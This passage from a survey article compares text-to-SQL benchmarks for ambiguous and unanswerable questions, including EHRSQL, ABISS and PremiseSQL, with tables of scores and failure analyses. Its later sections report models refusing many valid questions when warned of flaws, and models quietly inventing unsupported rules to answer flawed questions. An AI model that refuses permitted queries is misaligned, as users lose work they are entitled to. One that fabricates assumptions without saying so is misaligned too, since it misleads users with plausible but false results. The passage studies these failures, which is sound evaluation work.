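
The query writer alone returned 244 wrong queries on the test set. Catching errors reduced this to 162, and adding the detector reduced it only to 136. The confidence check made a much bigger difference. It adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens, which gives the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole query. A threshold of −0.4 therefore means that the model must give its query a probability of at least 67%. Here are some of the thresholds the team tried:

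| Threshold | Minimum probability of the query | Right responses | Wrong queries | RS(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 37% | 918 | 57 | 29.82 |
| −0.5 | 61% | 816 | 33 | 41.65 |
| −0.4 | 67% | 780 | 27 | 43.70 |
| −0.3 | 74% | 746 | 25 | 42.50 |
| −0.2 | 82% | 682 | 17 | 43.87 |

The score barely changes between −0.4 and −0.2 because the system loses about ten right responses for each wrong query it avoids. A hospital would notice the difference, though, because the stricter setting refuses about 100 more answerable questions. Adding up log probabilities tends to give longer queries lower totals, even when their tokens are just as probable, so this check is more likely to reject queries for complicated questions.

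Project PRIMUS also used SQLCoder, but without a chain. Joy, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Project PRIMUS at EHRSQL 2024*, gave the model the schema and told it to write "null" for unanswerable questions. They did not fine-tune it or check its output. The system produced 849 wrong queries, compared with 244 from LTRC-IIITH's fine-tuned query writer, which suggests that the lack of training on this database was more of a problem than the choice of model.

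### Advantages that a hospital would not have

Several of the best results depended on access to the test. The winner trained on the test questions, using guessed labels instead of the real answers. A live hospital system must answer each question before it can train on that question. It could instead train on last month's questions, which Jo and colleagues point out are easy to collect, but the competition didn't test whether guessed labels from one month help with new questions in the next.

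The top thresholds have a similar problem. Kim, Han and Kim uploaded a file that refused every question and learned from its score that 19.97% of the test was unanswerable. They then uploaded a file that answered every question and calculated that the model was right on about 92% of the answerable ones. They concluded that they had to discard at least 309 queries, and after further trials they settled on 425. They acknowledge that they tuned the system to the competition's score and that it is sensitive to new data. The winner's entropy threshold also depended on the expected share of unanswerable questions.

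A cutoff of 425 fixes the refusal rate at 36% of all questions, so it has the same weakness as EHRSQL's percentile threshold. A fixed confidence level would avoid this, but the hospital would have to set it using its own questions. KU-DMIS's falling scores show that performance can change quickly when the questions change.

The winner's rule of abstaining when a query returns no rows won't work well for real users either, because an empty result is sometimes the correct answer.

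Finally, every question concerned one small database that the systems had seen in training. The fine-tuned models learned from thousands of gold queries for that schema, so a hospital with a different schema would have to write similar examples to use the same method. SCARE, a later benchmark by Lee and colleagues, is a somewhat broader test because it covers three hospital databases with between 50 and 112 columns.

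### Later results on the same questions

The systems in the competition are from early 2024, and newer models no longer need fine-tuning to write good queries for this database. In *M3*, Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues (2025) let models look up the schema and run queries themselves. On 100 answerable questions from the competition's test set, Claude Sonnet 4 got 94 right and gpt-oss-20B, a small model that runs on a laptop, got 93. ProbGate's fine-tuned GPT-3.5 got about 92% of all the answerable questions right. The comparison is rough because people judged the *M3* answers, which is more lenient than automatic matching.

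gpt-oss-20B abstained on only 69 of 100 unanswerable questions. If this rate and its accuracy on answerable questions held for the whole test set, about 88% of its responses would be right, the same as the winner's. But it would write queries for about 72 unanswerable questions, so its RS(10) would be 26 at most, compared with the winner's 81. Claude Sonnet 4's score can't be estimated this way because the team didn't test it on unanswerable questions.

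*MEDIC* (2024), a later collection of tests for medical language models, includes the competition's task but reports only RS(0), the score without the penalty. Systems with similar RS(0) scores can differ widely in how many wrong queries they return. Before LTRC-IIITH added its confidence check, its system had an RS(0) of 83.55, slightly above PromptMind's 82.60, but it returned 136 wrong queries to PromptMind's 9.

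*CBR-to-SQL* (Nguyen, Moen and Marttinen, 2026) uses the data to study how accurately a model writes SQL when it retrieves similar examples, and does not consider abstention. The paper warns against comparing its execution accuracy directly with that of systems built to abstain, because those systems give up some right answers to avoid wrong ones.

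## ABISS: when the system may ask the user

The winner of the EHRSQL competition refused 130 answerable questions without telling the user why. But if a ward manager asked a colleague who knew SQL for "recent admissions", the colleague would ask how far back to go. If the manager asked about discharges, the colleague would explain that the table records only admissions. Wang and colleagues' study of a commercial product showed that an explanation like this is often enough for users to fix the question themselves.

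Two benchmarks test such conversations. PRACTIQ gives every model the same prewritten conversation, while in ABISS the conversation depends on what the model asks.

### PRACTIQ: four turns from a script

*PRACTIQ* contains about 2,800 conversations, built mainly from Spider. Of these, 1,034 start with an ordinary answerable question. The rest fall into four ambiguous and four unanswerable categories:

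| Category | Type | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns to return | Ambiguous | The maximum capacity of stadiums, which have standing and seating capacity | 171 |
| Two columns to filter on | Ambiguous | Ships lost in the "English Channel", which is both a port of origin and a destination | 105 |
| Several matching values | Ambiguous | The chemistry teacher, where the subjects are organic and physical chemistry | 122 |
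| Undefined term | Ambiguous | "Underage" patients | 303 |
| Missing column to return | Unanswerable | An airport's name, where the table has only its code, city and country | 482 |
| Missing column to filter on | Unanswerable | The surface area of Asia and Europe, with no column for continents | 236 |
| Missing value | Unanswerable | Car models by a maker that is not in the table | 170 |
| Missing link | Unanswerable | The singer of the album "Thriller", with no declared link between albums and singers | 213 |

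For most categories, the team changed the database and left the question alone, as Wang and colleagues did. They wrote the final query before the user's clarification. The stadium example shows how:

1. A language model replaces the column "capacity" with "standing capacity" and "seating capacity", which makes the question ambiguous.
2. A program puts one of the new columns into the gold query. This becomes the last turn of the conversation.
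3. A template supplies the system's clarifying question, and a language model writes a user's reply that fits the final query.
4. The team runs the query and discards the conversation if it fails. A language model then smooths the wording and checks that the question belongs in its category.

Editing a correct query leaves less room for error than having a model write a new one. SQL experts reviewed a sample of the problem questions and accepted the category of 94% of them.

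The team tested models from 2024 in two ways. In the first, a model saw only the question and the schema and had to choose among the nine categories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 74.3%, or 77.4% when it was also given exactly the right values from the database. People reached 88% on a sample. In the second, the model received the first three turns and wrote the final query. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 79.2% of the answerable questions right and 71.3% of the others.

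The script makes the second result hard to interpret. The clarifying question is already in the conversation, so the model never has to detect a problem. In the unanswerable conversations, the user replaces the original question with an answerable one. For example, after learning that the database has no airport names, the user asks for the airport's country instead. The final query answers this new question.

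Some of the labels are also doubtful. If a car maker is missing from the table, zero may be the right number of models. In the "Thriller" example, the album table has a singerId column and the singer table has a Singer_ID column. Joining the tables on these columns might give the right answer, if both use the same numbers for the same people.

### Eight categories of problem

Sullutrone and colleagues designed ABISS to test the step that PRACTIQ's script skips, which is deciding whether to ask. They sort problem questions into eight categories. The email and weather examples in this table are invented:

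| Category | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | Ambiguous | "professors and students in engineering" |
| Matching words to data | Ambiguous | Students' email addresses, where the table has personal and institutional ones |
| Vague word | Ambiguous | "List recent courses" |
| Missing fact about the user | Ambiguous | "What are my courses?" |
| Conflicting knowledge | Ambiguous | Student performance, with two incompatible definitions in the background knowledge |
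| Missing table, column or link | Unanswerable | The administrative staff in engineering |
| Missing outside knowledge | Unanswerable | Grades as letters, where the database stores numbers |
| Unrelated question | Unanswerable | Tomorrow's weather |

Three of these categories have two subcategories each. Adding two kinds of answerable question, with and without background knowledge, brings the total to 13 kinds. ABISS has no separate category for missing values, which avoids one of PRACTIQ's doubtful labels.

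### A panel of models writes and checks the questions

Three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-122B and Nemotron 3 Super, wrote the questions for 11 databases from BIRD and 11 from Spider. For each ambiguous question, the model also wrote two possible meanings, with a gold query for each. For each unanswerable question, it wrote an explanation of what was missing. The candidates then went through ten stages of checks. The last two columns show what share of the questions each stage removed, out of those it checked:

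| Stage | What a question needs to pass | ABISS-BIRD | ABISS-Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It does not repeat an earlier question | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 2 | Its gold query runs and returns data, and the two meanings give different results | 34.7% | 41.2% |
| 3 | It fits its category | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | Its gold query answers it | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 5 | If it comes with background knowledge, no model can answer it without that knowledge | 46.0% | 47.9% |
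| 6 | Another model reaches the gold result when it has all the information | 36.9% | 29.5% |
| 7 | If it is unanswerable, no other model finds an acceptable query | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| 8 | The explanation of what is missing is correct and specific | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 9 | It fits its own category better than similar ones | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 10 | It has the intended style, such as formal or colloquial | 2.0% | 1.6% |

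About 37% of the candidates remained, for a total of 5,855 questions, counting each meaning of an ambiguous question separately. At commercial prices, the process costs about $350, or 6 cents per question.

Stage 2 removes every gold query with an empty result, as BIRD and EHRSQL do. Stage 6 catches many bad gold queries, but it also discards questions that were too hard for the other two models. Stage 8 rejects explanations based only on an undeclared link if a join on matching columns could connect the data, so "Thriller" might not have passed.

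From the third stage on, the model that wrote a question is excluded from deciding whether to keep it. This rule matters because the models judged their own gold queries more leniently. Sullutrone and colleagues also built a second version of ABISS-BIRD in which Qwen3.5 did all the writing and checking and simulated the user. With the correct category in the prompt, Qwen3.5's execution accuracy was 6.8 points higher on this version than on the original, while GPT-OSS's was 1.6 points lower and Nemotron's was 4.3 points lower. In a further test, they traced Qwen3.5's advantage to the questions rather than the simulated user. On the original version, which was built with three models, they found no clear advantage for a model on its own questions.

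### One dialogue, step by step

Suppose someone asks a university database to list the professors and students in engineering. The request could mean all professors plus the engineering students, or only the professors and students in engineering. ABISS runs the question twice, with a simulated user for each meaning. The following dialogue is invented but follows the benchmark's rules.

In the first run, the user wants every professor. The system receives the user's question and the schema with some sample rows. It can write a query, ask the user a question, or explain why the database can't be used to answer the original one. Suppose it asks whether the professors also have to be in engineering.

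The three panel models compare this with the simulated user's hidden information and vote on a label. They call the system's question "relevant", because the hidden information settles it. One of them then replies, in the style of the original question, that only the students have to be in engineering. The system writes this query:

```sql
SELECT first_name, last_name FROM teachers
UNION ALL
SELECT first_name, last_name FROM students
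WHERE department = 'Engineering';
```

The result matches the gold query's result for this meaning, so the answer is right. In the second run, the user replies that the professors must be in engineering too, so the query needs a second filter. A system that writes the same query both times without asking can usually satisfy only one of the two users.

If the system asks how to sort the names, the panel labels the question "technical" and bases the reply on parts of the gold query. If it asks for the SQL itself or something off topic, it gets a fixed refusal. After three questions, the system must write a query or explain why it can't.

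An unanswerable question has no hidden meaning for the simulated user to reveal, so the user refuses every request for clarification. If someone asks for the administrative staff in engineering, the system should explain that the database has no data on such staff.

### How ABISS scores a dialogue

Before the dialogue, a model can classify the question. Recognition is the share of questions that it correctly calls answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable. Execution accuracy and feedback accuracy measure how the dialogue ends:

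execution accuracy = right queries / (answerable and ambiguous questions + unanswerable questions that got a query)

feedback accuracy = accepted explanations / (unanswerable questions + other questions that got an explanation)

A query counts as correct if it returns the gold result for the meaning the user had in mind, even if it also returns extra columns. An explanation counts as correct if most of the panel accepts it.

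Suppose a test has 60 answerable or ambiguous questions and 40 unanswerable ones. For the first 60 questions, the system writes 45 correct queries and 10 wrong ones, and says the other 5 have no answer. For the 40 unanswerable questions, it gives 32 good explanations and writes 8 queries. Its execution accuracy is 45/68, or 66%, and its feedback accuracy is 32/45, or 71%.

If the system had written wrong queries for those 5 questions instead of refusing them, its execution accuracy would have stayed the same and its feedback accuracy would have risen to 32/40, or 80%. ABISS therefore scores a wrong query higher than a refusal here, which is the opposite of how the reliability score ranks them.

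### Most of the difficulty is in noticing

Sullutrone and colleagues tested nine open models, with 7 to 125 billion parameters, and Claude Haiku 5.5. They used equal numbers of all 13 kinds of question, so 54% of the questions were ambiguous.

The models recognized nearly all of the answerable questions and more than 80% of the unanswerable ones, but they called about half of the ambiguous questions answerable. The four largest open models recognized 58 to 59% of the ambiguous questions, and the other five open models recognized 36 to 42%. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the highest overall recognition scores, 79.0% on ABISS-BIRD and 83.3% on ABISS-Spider. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 51.6% on ABISS-BIRD, slightly less than it would have scored by calling every question ambiguous.

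When the models identified a question as ambiguous, they named the right subcategory about 94% of the time. They usually detected vague words, missing facts about the user and conflicting definitions. They detected ambiguous sentence structure in at most a quarter of cases, perhaps because a request for "professors and students in engineering" contains no word that signals ambiguity, such as "recent" or "my".

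### What asking is worth

To measure the value of asking, the team compared the dialogue with two other conditions. In one, models had to respond at once. In the other, they received the intended meaning in advance. The table gives average execution accuracy on the ambiguous questions alone:

| What the model has | ABISS-BIRD | ABISS-Spider |
|---|---|---|
| The correct category, but no chance to ask | 20.3% | 24.8% |
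| Its own guess at the category, and a chance to ask | 53.7% | 68.0% |
| The correct category and a chance to ask | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| The correct category and the intended meaning | 72.4% | 84.6% |

The prompt behind the 20.3% result told the models that the question was ambiguous, and the four largest open models responded to 58 to 60% of these questions with an explanation instead of a query. The 20.3% is therefore not the accuracy of a model that simply guesses, and the jump to 64.6% exaggerates how much a typical system would gain from being able to ask.

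After a useful reply from the user, the models were only two or three points less accurate than in the last row, where they had the meaning from the start. Most of the remaining gap came from conversations in which they never asked. On ABISS-BIRD, they asked the user about 88% of the ambiguous questions when they had the correct category, but only 56% when they relied on their own classification.

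If a classifier placed in front of a text-to-SQL model picks the wrong category, the model may not ask a question that it would otherwise have asked. When Qwen3.8-Flash had classified an ambiguous question as answerable, it asked for clarification in only 0.8% of dialogues. Given the correct category, it asked in 89.5% of dialogues about the same questions. For ambiguous questions they had misclassified this way, the five smaller open models asked in 18% of cases when they saw their own wrong label, but in 45 to 47% when they saw no label.

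Checking whether several models agree would not solve this problem, because they tend to choose the same meaning. On questions where at least five models had a preferred meaning, an average of 94% of those models preferred the same one, compared with 64% if each had chosen at random. A system like PromptMind, which returns an answer when three models agree, could give half of these users the wrong result.

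A system can sometimes avoid both asking and guessing by returning the columns for both meanings. PRACTIQ includes such answers as a helpful alternative to a question, and ABISS counts them as correct. They made up nearly 30% of the correct answers to questions with two similar columns. A user may well find a table with both standing and seating capacity more convenient than another question, but it would be a problem for software that expects one number.

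ABISS also does not penalize needless clarification requests. When the prompt did not include a category, Qwen3.8-Flash asked for clarification on 2% of the answerable questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 42%. These requests had no measurable effect on accuracy, but real users might soon lose patience with Qwen2.5-7B.

### Explaining what is missing

The models did better on unanswerable questions. Average feedback accuracy on ABISS-BIRD was 82.4% when they relied on their own categories and 89.7% when they had the correct ones. On ABISS-Spider, the averages were 84.1% and 91.0%. The best model, Qwen3.8-Flash, reached 96.4% on both datasets with the correct categories.

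The remaining errors can be hard for a user to spot. One question depended on the meaning of "gold badge", which the database did not define, and a model defined it as a reputation of at least 1,000. Among models' queries for questions with missing outside knowledge, 64% used a number that appeared in neither the question nor the background knowledge, and 78% returned rows. The user would see a plausible list with no sign that the model had made up the rule.

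Asking for clarification made these errors more common. When models asked about an unanswerable question and got the fixed refusal, they went on to write a query 51% of the time, compared with 24% on the same questions when they had no chance to ask. A model that gets no useful reply should treat the information as still missing, but these models often supplied it themselves.

The panel accepted 97 to 99% of explanations for unanswerable questions, which looks lenient. Two people checked 200 of its verdicts and agreed with 95%, and most of the disagreements were over explanations that the panel should have rejected. The team also tested the panel by submitting the same vague sentence, that the database lacked the necessary information, for every unanswerable question. The panel accepted it for nearly all unrelated questions, where there is little else to explain, but for at most 9% of those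 with a missing table, column or link. Models therefore need specific explanations to score well on feedback accuracy, except on unrelated questions.

### How far to trust the panel

ABISS calls a question "unanswerable" if two models other than the writer tried and failed to produce a query that the panel would accept. This doesn't prove that the question is unanswerable, since another model might find a correct query. Two database experts checked 40 of these questions and agreed that 39 were unanswerable, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

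The gold queries are a bigger problem, since the experts judged 83.1% of a sample to be correct, with 92.5% on ABISS-Spider but only 73.8% on ABISS-BIRD. Even when given the intended meaning in advance, models scored 72.4% on ABISS-BIRD's ambiguous questions, and wrong gold queries may account for much of the shortfall. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores, because the same errors affect every model.

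The experts judged at least one of the two meanings unnatural in 16% of the ambiguous questions they checked. A model that sensibly ignored such a meaning and answered directly would lose points.

The simulated user is also easier to deal with than a real one. It has one fixed meaning in mind and replies clearly to any question that the panel considers relevant. When people checked 220 of its turns, they agreed with 94.6% of the labels, after weighting, and found no reply that leaked SQL or schema details. Its main fault was sometimes refusing reasonable questions. A real ward manager might reply "the usual ones" or not know which definition of "recent" the hospital uses. Sullutrone and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test vague or mistaken replies, so the 64.6% probably overstates how well the same models would do with real users.

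### BIRD-Interact: several ambiguities at once

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a simulated user, but all 600 of its tasks are ambiguous, so it doesn't test whether a system can recognize an unanswerable question. Twelve trained annotators took clear database tasks and made them ambiguous, for instance by using vaguer words or hiding a definition from the model. The tasks average about four ambiguities, and each includes a follow-up request. Some tasks change the database instead of only reading from it. The model can ask only a limited number of questions.

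The scores are much lower than on ABISS, but they are not comparable because the models tested here are from 2025 and the tasks are longer and harder. In a structured conversation, GPT-5 completed both parts of 8.67% of the tasks, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed both parts of 16.33%. GPT-5 reached 17.00% when it could explore the database as an agent. GPT-5 also did significantly better when it received the clarifications that two other models had obtained, which agrees with ABISS's finding that models lose much of their accuracy by failing to ask the right question.

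Huo and colleagues also tested the simulated user. When a model asked for something that the user should not reveal, such as the answer, ordinary simulators responded improperly up to 67.4% of the time. Their own simulator sorts each request into one of three types before replying, which reduced this rate to as little as 2.7%. On 100 tasks, seven models' success rates with this simulator correlated at 0.84 with their success rates with human users, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary simulator. These correlations are rough because they are based on only seven models.

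ABISS and BIRD-Interact differ in which details warrant a question to the user. ABISS treats sort order as a side issue. In *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, Liu and Erdelt (2026) counted 1,550 ambiguities in the smaller version of BIRD-Interact, about 30% of which concern details such as sort order, rounding or the treatment of empty values.

ABISS compares two ways of finding what to ask. A model can read the question and list whatever is unclear, which works well for vague words and missing formulas. It can also write ten different queries and compare them, which reveals choices it would otherwise make silently, such as whether to count empty values. On three open models, combining the two methods found at least 6 percentage points more of the ambiguities than either method alone, and needed only three calls to the model.

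Liu and Erdelt also found a flaw in how BIRD-Interact's simulator credits questions. The simulator can match each question to only one ambiguity, even if the question covers both a vague term and the hidden definition behind it. The measured detection rate for hidden definitions was therefore only 20 to 30%, however good the questions were. When Liu and Erdelt allowed several matches per question, the rate for the same questions rose by about 55 points.

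## PremiseSQL: how current models treat flawed questions

In ABISS, the model is told that it may ask the user a question or explain what is missing. An ordinary text-to-SQL prompt only requests a query. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) tested how 16 recent models respond to flawed questions under such a prompt, and how much a warning helps. Without a warning, the models detected about a third of the flaws. When the prompt stated emphatically that the question was flawed, they detected 93%, but they also refused nearly half of the valid questions.

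### Nine kinds of flaw

PremiseSQL contains 1,800 flawed questions, 200 of each kind. Each one is paired with the Spider or BIRD question it came from. For example, "How many tweets have been posted on Wednesday?" is paired with a question about how many tweets are likely to be posted next Wednesday, which requires a forecast. A model that refuses every question gets only the flawed half of the benchmark right.

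| Kind of flaw | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The product with the highest sales in 2018 | "Sales" could mean orders, items sold or revenue |
| Unclear intent | "what is the situation with their followers" | The user could want a list, a count or a ranking |
| Contradiction within the question | A film released both in 1945 and after 2000 | A film has only one release date |
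| Contradiction with the schema | An actor's email address | No table has email addresses |
| Missing condition | Coins that rose in price "in that day" | The question gives no date |
| Missing part of the schema | The powers of Hunter Zolomon | The model doesn't see the tables it needs |
| Undefined concept | A user's "impactful reviews" | Nothing defines "impactful" |
| Beyond SQL | The genres a director will improve in over five years | This is a prediction |
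| Outside knowledge | Films nominated for an Oscar | The database has no nominations |

Not all of these are unanswerable under the formal definition. Ambiguous questions don't meet it, and a question that contradicts itself can have a correct query. For example, a query for films released both in 1945 and after 2000 correctly returns no rows. The correct response in PremiseSQL is still to abstain. That makes sense if the user made a mistake and would want to know, but returning the empty result doesn't give the user false information.

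For eight of the nine kinds, the team made the flawed questions in three steps:

1. GPT-5.1 received an original question with its schema and gold query, and rewrote the question to add exactly one flaw without hinting at it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the result. Its instructions were to look for problems first and to reject any borderline case.
3. People reviewed the questions that Gemini had accepted.

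GPT-5.1 wrote 15,192 candidate questions. Gemini accepted 6,408 of them and the human reviewers accepted 2,248, of which the team kept 1,600. Ambiguous questions were the hardest to produce, and only 200 of 4,280 were usable. Of the 1,108 questions that contradicted the schema, 350 passed.

The remaining 200 questions are unchanged originals, but the team hid 30% of the schema that the gold query needs, much as TriageSQL deletes columns. These questions did not go through the three steps, so some may still be answerable from the rest of the schema.

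### Three prompts and five scores

Each model received every question under three prompts, for a total of 172,800 replies. Every prompt included the schema and required the model to return either a query or null, along with a reason.

| Prompt | What it adds to the schema and question |
|---|---|
| No warning | "Generate SQL to answer the question." |
| Mild warning | The same instruction, after a warning that the question "may contain errors" and that the model must check its validity |
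| Stated flaw | A statement that the question "is logically flawed and contains incorrect premises", and an instruction to explain the problem |

The claim in the last prompt is true for the flawed questions and false for the originals. It tests whether a model will contradict its instructions when the evidence is against them. With the mild-warning and stated-flaw prompts, the model must also say whether it considers the question valid.

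Lin and colleagues use three scores for the flawed questions and two for the originals:

| Score | Questions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flawed | How often the model recognizes that something is wrong |
| Type | Flawed | How often it also identifies the right problem |
| Withholding | Flawed | 2 points for no query, 1 for a partial or invalid one and 0 for a complete one, as a share of the maximum |
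| Generation | Original | How often the model writes a query |
| Validity | Original | How often it calls the question valid |

Generation counts any query, right or wrong, so the team also ran the models' queries for 1,726 original questions with usable gold queries. The queries that models wrote returned the gold result 72% of the time with no warning or a mild one, and 76% of the time when the warning stated a flaw. The warnings therefore reduced the number of correct answers by making models refuse, not by making their SQL worse.

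### What a warning changes

These are the averages for the 16 models:

| | No warning | Mild warning | Stated flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 31.9% | 67.2% | 93.1% |
| Type | 31.1% | 61.9% | 79.0% |
| Withholding | 17.7% | 63.5% | 93.6% |
| Generation | 98.8% | 90.3% | 52.3% |
| Validity | Not asked | 82.6% | 32.1% |

Without a warning, models often mention a problem with the question but write a query anyway, so their detection rates are well above their withholding rates. When asked how many serious allergies a patient had, GPT-5.4 noted that the table doesn't record severity, then counted all the patient's allergies as "the closest interpretation".

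The mild warning is clearly worthwhile for most models. It doubles average detection and lowers generation by less than nine points.

The high detection under the stated flaw is much less impressive, because a model can achieve it by agreeing with the prompt. When models called a question invalid, they were right 80% of the time under the mild warning but only 59% under the stated flaw. Half the test questions are flawed, so random "invalid" verdicts would be right 50% of the time.

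The drop in generation is harder to interpret. The stated-flaw prompt includes only an instruction to explain, not one to generate SQL, so some models may have returned null for that reason. The validity score is better evidence that the models accepted the false statement, since they labeled only 32.1% of the originals valid.

### The 16 models compared

This table lists the models by how many flaws they detected without a warning:

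| Model | Detection, no warning | Detection, mild warning | Generation, mild warning | Detection, stated flaw | Generation, stated flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 67.3% | 96.9% | 85.3% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2% | 89.8% | 45.5% | 97.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 41.7% | 71.7% | 95.5% | 93.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 39.9% | 78.0% | 94.2% | 96.4% | 25.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 38.6% | 65.2% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 56.3% |
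| Qwen3.5-122B | 35.1% | 71.1% | 80.7% | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% | 72.3% | 73.7% | 96.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 31.2% | 62.9% | 95.9% | 89.8% | 28.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 30.5% | 68.3% | 96.2% | 93.8% | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 57.9% | 96.2% | 89.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.2% | 70.6% | 99.5% | 92.3% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 48.1% | 96.5% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
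| GPT-5.4 | 26.1% | 70.2% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.7% | 62.5% | 92.6% | 93.2% | 31.1% |
| ChatGLM-5.1 | 22.8% | 59.9% | 98.1% | 95.7% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 14.7% | 58.6% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 97.4% |

When nothing in the prompt suggested looking for flaws, even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49.2% of them. Newer models often did better than older ones from the same company in this setting. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 28.1%, while GPT-6.1-Sol detected 41.7% and GPT-5.4 detected 26.1%. Under the mild warning, the difference between the two GPT models was within chance variation.

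Within the Qwen family, larger models did no better. Under the mild warning, the 35-billion-parameter model detected more flaws than the two larger ones and refused fewer valid questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 datasets that were not about SQL, similarly found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. It also found that training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average, an effect PremiseSQL does not test.

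Gemini 3.1 Pro was the hardest to mislead. It wrote queries for 94.1% of the original questions under the stated flaw and called 70.4% of the originals valid, the highest share of any model. LLaMA 4 Maverick wrote even more queries but called only 36.3% of the originals valid, so it often told users that a valid question was flawed and then answered it. Qwen3.5-397B refused almost every question.

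### Obvious flaws and quiet ones

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of flaw. These are the results under the mild warning, again averaged over all 16 models:

| Kind of flaw | Detection | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the question | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Contradiction with the schema | 92.3% | 91.5% |
| Beyond SQL | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Outside knowledge | 86.1% | 84.1% |
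| Undefined concept | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| Missing condition | 61.1% | 54.3% |
| Missing part of the schema | 58.6% | 47.4% |
| Ambiguity | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Unclear intent | 19.3% | 13.1% |

Models notice a flaw when something in the question is plainly impossible, but they usually miss it when the question only leaves a choice open, as we would expect from the ABISS results.

An ambiguous question also has more than one reasonable response. In one example, a user asks "What are all the titles?" of a database where both songs and albums have titles. Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the ambiguity and returned both sets of titles. PremiseSQL gives this response no points for withholding, whereas ABISS accepts answers that cover both meanings. Asking the user which titles they meant would also be a good response, but PremiseSQL has no dialogue.

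The 34-point gap between questions about an email address that no table records and questions with a partly hidden schema is more surprising, since the needed data is missing in both cases. GPT-5.1 may have chosen data that was obviously missing, while hiding part of a schema can leave a similar column behind. The hidden-schema questions also did not go through the review, so some of the queries that models wrote for them may have been correct.

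These differences matter because PremiseSQL has equal numbers of each kind of flaw, while real users' questions do not. In Wang and colleagues' study of a commercial product, 55% of the problem questions were ambiguous and 30% needed a missing column. If we match the study's categories to the closest ones in PremiseSQL and weight them by how often they occurred, leaving out missing values, which have no counterpart, average detection under the mild warning falls from 67% to about 51%. The match is rough, but the overall average probably overstates how well models would detect the flaws in real users' questions.

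### When only one question in twenty is flawed

Half of PremiseSQL's questions are flawed, which makes false refusals look less costly than they would be in most workplaces. Suppose a hospital's staff ask 1,000 questions, of which 50 are flawed, and the system uses the mild warning. If the benchmark's rates carried over, three of the models would do this:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-35B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
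|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws detected, out of 50 | 35 | 39 | 45 |
| Valid questions refused, out of 950 | 5 | 55 | 518 |

DeepSeek V3.2 has the highest detection rate of all 16 models under this prompt, but it catches 10 more flaws than Gemini while refusing 513 more valid questions, so few hospitals would want it. Qwen3.5-35B catches 4 more flaws than Gemini and refuses 50 more valid questions, which could be worthwhile only where a wrong answer does a lot of harm.

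The same arithmetic makes a typical model's verdicts look much worse. With the mild warning, the 16 models on average judged about 70% of the flawed questions and 17% of the originals "invalid". Among the hospital's 1,000 questions, that would be 35 correct "invalid" verdicts and about 166 false alarms. About one in six "invalid" verdicts would be right, compared with four in five on the benchmark. Under the stated flaw, about one in fourteen would be right.

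Detection and generation also don't measure whether the answers to valid questions are right. In the team's check, about 72% of the queries matched the gold result. At that accuracy, answering raises TrustSQL's reliability score on average only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 2.6. If 72% held for each model, a heavier penalty would make all three score lower than a system that never answers, however well they detected flaws. A hospital would also need to check the queries themselves.

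### How models make a flawed question answerable

Lin and colleagues also studied what goes wrong when a model fails to identify the flaw. They sampled 8,000 such replies, 500 from each model, and had GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 check them for four patterns. A pattern counted only if both models found it, and one reply could show several.

| Pattern | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
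| Adding an unsupported assumption | Treating an allergy as serious if its description contains "serious" or "severe" | 72.6% |
| Misreading the schema or sample rows | Concluding that a value doesn't exist because it isn't in the few rows shown | 10.8% |
| Changing a contradiction | Turning "and" into "or" so that both conditions can hold | 1.4% |
| Dropping a condition | Leaving out one of two incompatible requirements | 0.9% |

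For example, when asked how many tweets were likely next Wednesday, LLaMA 4 Maverick substituted a count of tweets from past Wednesdays, which a user could easily mistake for a forecast.

The mix of failures depended on the prompt. When the prompt gave no warning, 81% of failures involved an unsupported assumption and 1.5% involved a misreading of the schema or sample rows. When the prompt stated a flaw, these shares were 31% and 58%.

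Models failed far less often when the flaw was stated, so the shares of failures alone can mislead. The type scores imply that models failed to identify the flaw in 69% of replies with no warning and 21% with a stated flaw. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives a rough estimate of how common each pattern was among all replies to flawed questions. Unsupported assumptions fell from about 56% to 7%, while misreadings rose from about 1% to 12%. The estimate is rough because the sample left out the hidden-schema questions and replies that the graders disagreed about.

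This suggests that the stronger prompt prevents one kind of mistake but introduces another. A model that infers the question is flawed, but can't find the actual flaw, may report one that doesn't exist. The user then gets a misleading explanation instead of a false number, and may try to fix a part of the question that was fine.

Models refused valid questions for similar reasons:

- Qwen3.5-397B would not count Wednesday's tweets because the schema did not prove whether the table stored "Wednesday" or an abbreviation.
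- DeepSeek V3.2 would not find the most common first name because the table had only full names, although SQL can extract the first word.
- Claude Opus 5.5 would not look up when "Roma" hosted the Olympic Games because the city was not in the sample rows. It did this without any warning in the prompt.

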